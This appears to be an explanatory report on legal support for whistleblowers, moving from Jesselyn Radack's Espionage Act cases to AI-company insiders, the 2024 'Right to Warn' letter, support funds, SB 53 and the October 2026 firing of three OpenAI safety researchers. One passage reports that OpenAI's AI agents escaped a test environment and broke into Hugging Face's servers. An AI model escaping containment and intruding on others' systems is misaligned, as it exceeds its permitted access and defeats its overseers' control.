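- Dan Meyer ran the intelligence agencies' own whistleblowing program, and lost his job after becoming a whistleblower himself.

MacLean's case is weak evidence about internal channels because he was fired for a disclosure to a reporter, but it does show that a legal victory can bring little benefit. Parkinson's case supports their argument more strongly than they suggest. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that FBI employees like him could not use whistleblower retaliation as a defense when appealing their dismissal, so his success rested on other grounds.

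Radack's most frequent example is Drake. She told Reason, in *Here is Why Edward Snowden Couldn't Have Gone Through 'Proper Channels'*, that Drake and three other NSA officials came under criminal investigation for using proper channels. The FBI was investigating the wiretapping leak, although the complaint may have led agents to the four officials. Radack's accounts also differ on who exposed Drake. Her 2021 essay says the Defense Department's inspector general did, as GAP had alleged in court. "Defective by Design", her contribution to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, says the NSA's inspector general did. Both accounts omit that Drake had also been writing to a reporter.

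Others share her general view. PEN America, which campaigns for free expression, wrote that intelligence employees face "three abysmal choices": risk their careers by reporting internally, risk jail by going to the media, or stay silent.

Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit founded in 2017, takes a different approach, helping people report wrongdoing only to those who may lawfully receive the information. The group says, "Whistleblowing is not necessarily the same as leaking," and warns that people who leak classified information may face prosecution. Its help is free unless the client wins a monetary reward, and can include counseling, temporary rent or mortgage support, and help finding a job. Potential clients contact the group through SecureDrop, an encrypted submission system, and it does not represent anyone until both sides have signed an agreement.

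Its founder, John Tye, had used this route himself. As a State Department official, he learned that the NSA was collecting Americans' communications without warrants under a presidential order. He paid two lawyers $13,000 to guide him and took his concerns to two inspectors general and the House Intelligence Committee. Nobody prosecuted him, but the order remained in force.

The best evidence that lawful channels can work is the Ukraine complaint of August 2019. An intelligence officer reported to the intelligence community's inspector general that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. It reached Congress in September and led to Trump's impeachment by the House in December, without the officer leaking a classified document. Mark Zaid, one of Tye's former lawyers and a co-founder of Whistleblower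 Aid, helped represent the officer.

In "Defective by Design", written during the impeachment hearings, Radack called the case "more exception than rule". The acting director of national intelligence had held the complaint back while he consulted the White House. Radack argued that he might have buried it if its existence had not leaked to the press. She also warned that retaliation could come later, perhaps years later. In April 2020 Trump fired the inspector general who had forwarded the complaint.

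Going to the press can also fail. Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official, criticized Trump anonymously in *The New York Times* in 2018 and openly in 2020. In *More Trump whistleblowers are thinking about coming forward. They should*, Taylor (2026) regrets not filing formal complaints with a whistleblower group's help. He writes that many of his allegations never led to an investigation, and that formal complaints are harder to ignore than headlines.

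Neither side has shown how often its preferred route succeeds. Radack and McClellan mention hundreds of whistleblowers who quietly left or lost, but give no source for the number, and successful internal complaints may stay secret too. Their cases show convincingly that official channels often fail to protect careers, but not that leaking is safer, since the leakers Hale and Albury went to prison and Marcato and Parkinson did not.

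The two sides are closer on legal advice. Radack and McClellan acknowledge that internal channels sometimes work, and suggest that the successes tend to involve senior officials, powerful allies and a lawyer hired before the disclosure. Whistleblower Aid exists to provide that lawyer. Its approach is safer for someone who has not yet disclosed anything, but it offers much less to someone already under investigation for a leak, as Hale was.

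### Has Radack defended the most Espionage Act defendants?

Radack is sometimes credited with defending more people charged under the Espionage Act than any other lawyer. Her published biographies describe a broader group of clients. Salon's *Jesselyn Radack* lists Snowden and "a dozen other individuals investigated or charged". WHISPeR refers to clients who were "investigated, charged, or prosecuted". A biography on Cato Unbound includes Bryant, who was never charged.

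Four of the clients WHISPeR names were charged under the Espionage Act: Drake, Kiriakou, Snowden and Hale. Other lawyers led the criminal defense of the three who appeared in court. Plato Cacheris, one of Kiriakou's lawyers, had defended more people in such cases than WHISPeR had, including the spies Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, and Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon analyst who passed secrets to lobbyists.

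Radack may hold the record if the claim covers whistleblower counsel and people under investigation. But many of her clients are confidential, and the figures come from biographies rather than an independent count.

### Leak hunts and the cases of October 2026

Since Trump returned to office in 2025, Radack has written about pressure on the whole federal workforce. In *Salon* in March 2025, she criticized leak hunts under Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, and Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence. In "Gag Me with an NDA", published in June 2026, she attacked the administration's use of secrecy agreements. She also argued in October 2025 that John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, deserved fair treatment after his indictment under the Espionage Act, though she called him a "warmonger".

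Prosecutors brought two more Espionage Act cases in October 2026. On October 23 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor, on a charge of transmitting national defense information. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026), he gave secrets to a romantic partner, knowing that the partner intended to publish them.

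*DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (Gosztola, 2026) describes how the FBI says it identified Brinksman. Investigators compared the people who had opened five CIA reports on Israel and the Iran war with those who had visited the journalist's newsletter. Six of the people who had opened reports had also visited the newsletter, but only Brinksman had viewed all five reports and the matching articles. Phone records showed more than 800 calls or attempted calls between him and the journalist in 2026.

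Prosecutors wanted Brinksman held before trial, arguing that he might sell or reveal the secrets he remembered. His lawyer, federal public defender Geremy Kamens, replied that this reasoning would keep every such defendant in jail. A magistrate judge ordered Brinksman's release on October 27, and a second judge upheld the order. Gosztola (2026), in *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail*, calls bail in these cases "incredibly rare", but Drake, Kiriakou and Hale were free while awaiting trial.

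The other defendant is James Comey, the former FBI director. On October 5 prosecutors filed two Espionage Act counts over an alleged leak to *The New York Times* ten years earlier, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information*. Comey, whose lawyers include Patrick Fitzgerald, says he is innocent. Radack has long complained that senior officials escape the punishment lower-ranking sources receive, citing Petraeus, who gave classified material to his biographer. Comey's case is an exception, but hardly a sign of even-handed enforcement, because it is the Justice Department's third attempt to charge a prominent opponent of the president, and two earlier sets of prosecutors investigated the leak and declined to bring charges.

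The case may fail on timing. Prosecutors used a criminal information, a charging document that does not need a grand jury's approval. A Justice Department spokesperson told CBS News that they did so to stop the time limit from expiring (*DOJ takes steps to charge James Comey again*). Law professor Jack Goldsmith (2026) argues in *DOJ's Third Effort to Get Comey Is Another Loser* that an information is not enough because the law requires an indictment within ten years. Comey's lawyers asked a federal court in late October to dismiss the case.

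## Legal support for insiders at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Insiders at AI companies usually stay quiet because of contracts, not the Espionage Act. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting for OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from ever criticizing the company. He expected to lose his vested equity, the stake he had already earned, as a result. The equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* cites press estimates that it was worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

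The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed, so its terms stayed secret until Kokotajlo mentioned his refusal online and Kelsey Piper of Vox investigated. The day after her article appeared on May 17, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the clause from its standard exit agreement and promised to release most former employees from it. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he was hired, so he could criticize OpenAI but not reveal what he had learned there in confidence.

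On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity." An employee who thought a model was dangerous might have no broken law to report. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous reporting, tolerate open criticism and not retaliate against employees who shared confidential information about risks.

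Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group for free. He had approached Kokotajlo after the Vox article, when Kokotajlo had already turned down the agreement. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that the company's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations and required employees to get approval before telling federal officials anything. The SEC has not announced any action.

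Publicity accomplished more here than legal work, since OpenAI changed its terms before anyone had published the letter or filed the complaint. But the change was voluntary, and Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI or any other AI company could still propose similar terms.

### Where an AI insider can get help

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs the *Contact Hub*, a directory of seven organizations that support whistleblowers, including Whistleblower Aid, the Government Accountability Project (GAP) and WHISPeR. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask outside experts questions without revealing confidential information. When people ask AIWI for help choosing an organization, it warns them not to describe their concern, because those conversations are not legally privileged and could come out in a lawsuit.

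Money is a bigger obstacle for these insiders than it was for Drake or Hale in one respect. Both men eventually had public defenders, but someone who sues over a dismissal has no right to a free lawyer. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000 and compares three groups that help to pay them:

- **LASST** (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) runs a fund for whistleblowing about AI safety that covers legal costs in the United States. Employees, former employees, contractors and other insiders can apply without proving financial need. So can supporters such as relatives and journalists, whose need the fund does consider. It pays for advice before a disclosure, retaliation suits, responses to subpoenas and technical experts, but not for living expenses or counseling.
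- **Psst.org** helps technology and AI workers worldwide. It pays court costs, living expenses during a case, counseling, security and media training, but only limited fees for outside lawyers. Its encrypted "Safe" matches workers who have similar concerns so that they can come forward together.
- **The Signals Network** has supported whistleblowers since 2017, in government and healthcare as well as technology. It covers outside lawyers and the same personal costs as Psst.org, though not long-term living expenses.

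All three decide case by case, and all offer their own free legal advice. AIWI recommends contacting one of them before taking any action, including making an internal complaint, which can itself provoke retaliation. Contacting them does not commit an insider to a disclosure. AIWI's *LASST* advises insiders to write from a new encrypted email account, never use a work device, and leave anything confidential or classified out of the first message.

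The funds support only lawful whistleblowing and will not help anyone disclose illegally obtained information. This makes them more like Whistleblower Aid than Radack, who takes clients already suspected of leaking. A fund might not pay to defend an AI employee accused of taking documents.

There is little evidence yet of how much this support changes outcomes. AIWI has published 22 cases of insiders at AI and other technology companies. It names six of the insiders and knows of legal support for three of them. All six tried internal channels first, and in each case the company changed something. But AIWI chose the 22 cases from more than 70, so they may not be typical. One of the six, Lukasz Krupski, won two legal cases after reporting safety problems at Tesla. He received about £10,000 and is still unemployed.

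### The connection to Radack

WHISPeR calls AI "the new frontier of whistleblowing" because the law lags behind the technology. But according to its profile in the directory, WHISPeR may not suit "purely corporate" whistleblowers, a description that fits Kokotajlo and many other AI insiders. The profile lists Lisa Ling as an AI whistleblower, although her disclosures concerned the military's drone program. None of the clients named in the profile is known for disclosures about a company that develops advanced AI.

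Nothing in AIWI's accounts of LASST, Psst.org or The Signals Network suggests that any of them modeled itself on WHISPeR. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, was a commercial litigator. Radack's work is therefore an earlier parallel to these groups rather than their origin. GAP, her former employer, is more directly involved because it takes corporate cases and has endorsed the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers.

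### The OpenAI firings of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the incident. Around October 1 it fired three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and on commitments between companies to keep AI models monitorable. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

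Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on October 8. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to *The Information*, which had reported on concerns about monitoring OpenAI's newest model. They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required.

Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was the way he communicated with METR, and that the company put nothing in writing, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting work and later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department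 failed to do so. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The company added in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the three researchers had broken the rules more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company has not published details of the violations.

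Later in October, Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people use them for ordinary privacy, but they also make it harder for the researchers to prove what they wrote.

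Koch (2026) stresses in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI fired the three employees two days after its president signed a White House accord committing AI companies to work with independent evaluators. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer. The timing is embarrassing for OpenAI but is weak evidence of its motive.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers for sharing safety information. They set a deadline of November 13 but, as members of the minority party, could not compel an answer. No reply from OpenAI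 is publicly known.

The researchers' letter names no lawyer, and it is not publicly known who, if anyone, represents them. As in Drake's case, a public campaign and a legal defense could conflict. The lawmakers' description implies that the three disclosed a danger to outsiders, but the three say they shared nothing confidential.

### What the law protects in December 2026

California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report a violation of law to the government or inside the company. SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, also bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against an employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 53 also protects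 reports that a developer has broken the law's own safety and transparency rules. The employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025) criticizes late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed its special protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lawyer for one of these employees can seek an injunction and recover legal fees if the suit succeeds. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

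The three OpenAI researchers may well qualify as covered employees under SB 53, but METR and Redwood Research are not among the law's permitted recipients of disclosures. The researchers' better claim would be that OpenAI punished them for a warning they had given internally, and they would have to identify that warning.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2, 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting such a risk may be a breach in Europe even when it is legal in the United States. Workers can report internally or to the authorities, and can go public if those reports bring no adequate response or the danger is imminent. If an employer punishes a worker for reporting, a lawyer can ask a national court for interim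 relief, and the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons. The directive also shields workers from liability for revealing trade secrets when they follow its rules. It probably offers little to someone who works in San Francisco for an American company.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let outsiders steal AI technology, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this standard is considerably broader than SB 53's. A whistleblower's lawyer could file a complaint with the Labor Department and then sue in federal court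 for reinstatement, double back pay and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration. Luskin would also protect employees who report that a company has ignored its own safety procedures.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Neither measure had become law by late August, and no reports of passage have appeared since. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal that could suspend parts of SB 53, depending on its final wording.

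Grassley's bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, as Bullock and Arnold note. It would therefore probably not have covered the researchers' conversations with METR or Greenblatt. Most federal employees, by contrast, can take unclassified evidence of danger to a reporter.

### Government and company secrecy compared

| | Thomas Drake | Daniel Kokotajlo | Korbak, Balesni and Wang |
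|---|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy rule** | Espionage Act and NSA secrecy agreements | Confidentiality terms from his hiring; he refused a further agreement not to criticize OpenAI | OpenAI's policies on sensitive information |
| **Penalty threatened** | Prison | Loss of up to about $2 million in equity | Dismissal |
| **Channels open** | Inspectors general and congressional committees | Internal reporting; government agencies if a law was broken | Internal reporting; state and federal authorities, with SB 53 covering catastrophic risks |
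| **Legal help** | A private lawyer, then public defenders, with GAP as whistleblower counsel | Lessig, after the dispute became public | None publicly known |
| **Outcome** | Felony charges dropped; probation for a misdemeanor; career lost | OpenAI promised not to cancel his equity and dropped the clause | Jobs lost; dispute unresolved |

The biggest difference is the threat of prison. OpenAI could take away a job or equity, or sue, but it could not prosecute anyone. Insiders could still be charged with stealing trade secrets, a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years. But that crime requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, which a person who only warns the authorities would normally lack.

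WHISPeR cannot accept a classified document from a client, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a worker to give a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official for the sole purpose of reporting a suspected violation of law. This protection does not cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal, which was the gap the "Right to Warn" signatories had identified.

Companies have an advantage in hunting for leaks because the constitutional limits on FBI searches do not bind private employers. In February 2026, according to AIWI, anonymous insiders revealed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared leaked news stories with internal messages and documents to identify who had access to the information. The FBI found the CIA contractor Ian Brinksman in a similar way.

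### Classified work at AI companies

Radack's experience applies more directly when an AI company works for the military or the intelligence agencies. An engineer with a security clearance who leaks classified material from such a contract would be subject to the same law as Hale, and the AI defense funds might refuse to help.

An engineer whose concern involves nothing classified is in a better position. According to AIWI, the Pentagon asked Anthropic in January 2026 to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract, and engineers expressed concern internally. Federal law already protects employees of defense contractors who report legal violations related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The protection covers reports to Congress, an inspector general or their own management, but not to the press.

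Government requests to restrict research create a less certain risk. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to their findings about weaknesses in existing systems.

An agency's request does not in itself make a company's research classified. But the Espionage Act can cover unclassified defense information, and the new restrictions could help prosecutors argue that the findings were closely held. It is unclear whether a court would accept that argument for research that a private company did on its own. An employee who wanted to reveal the findings, or object publicly to their suppression, would need advice on the Espionage Act as well as trade secrets.
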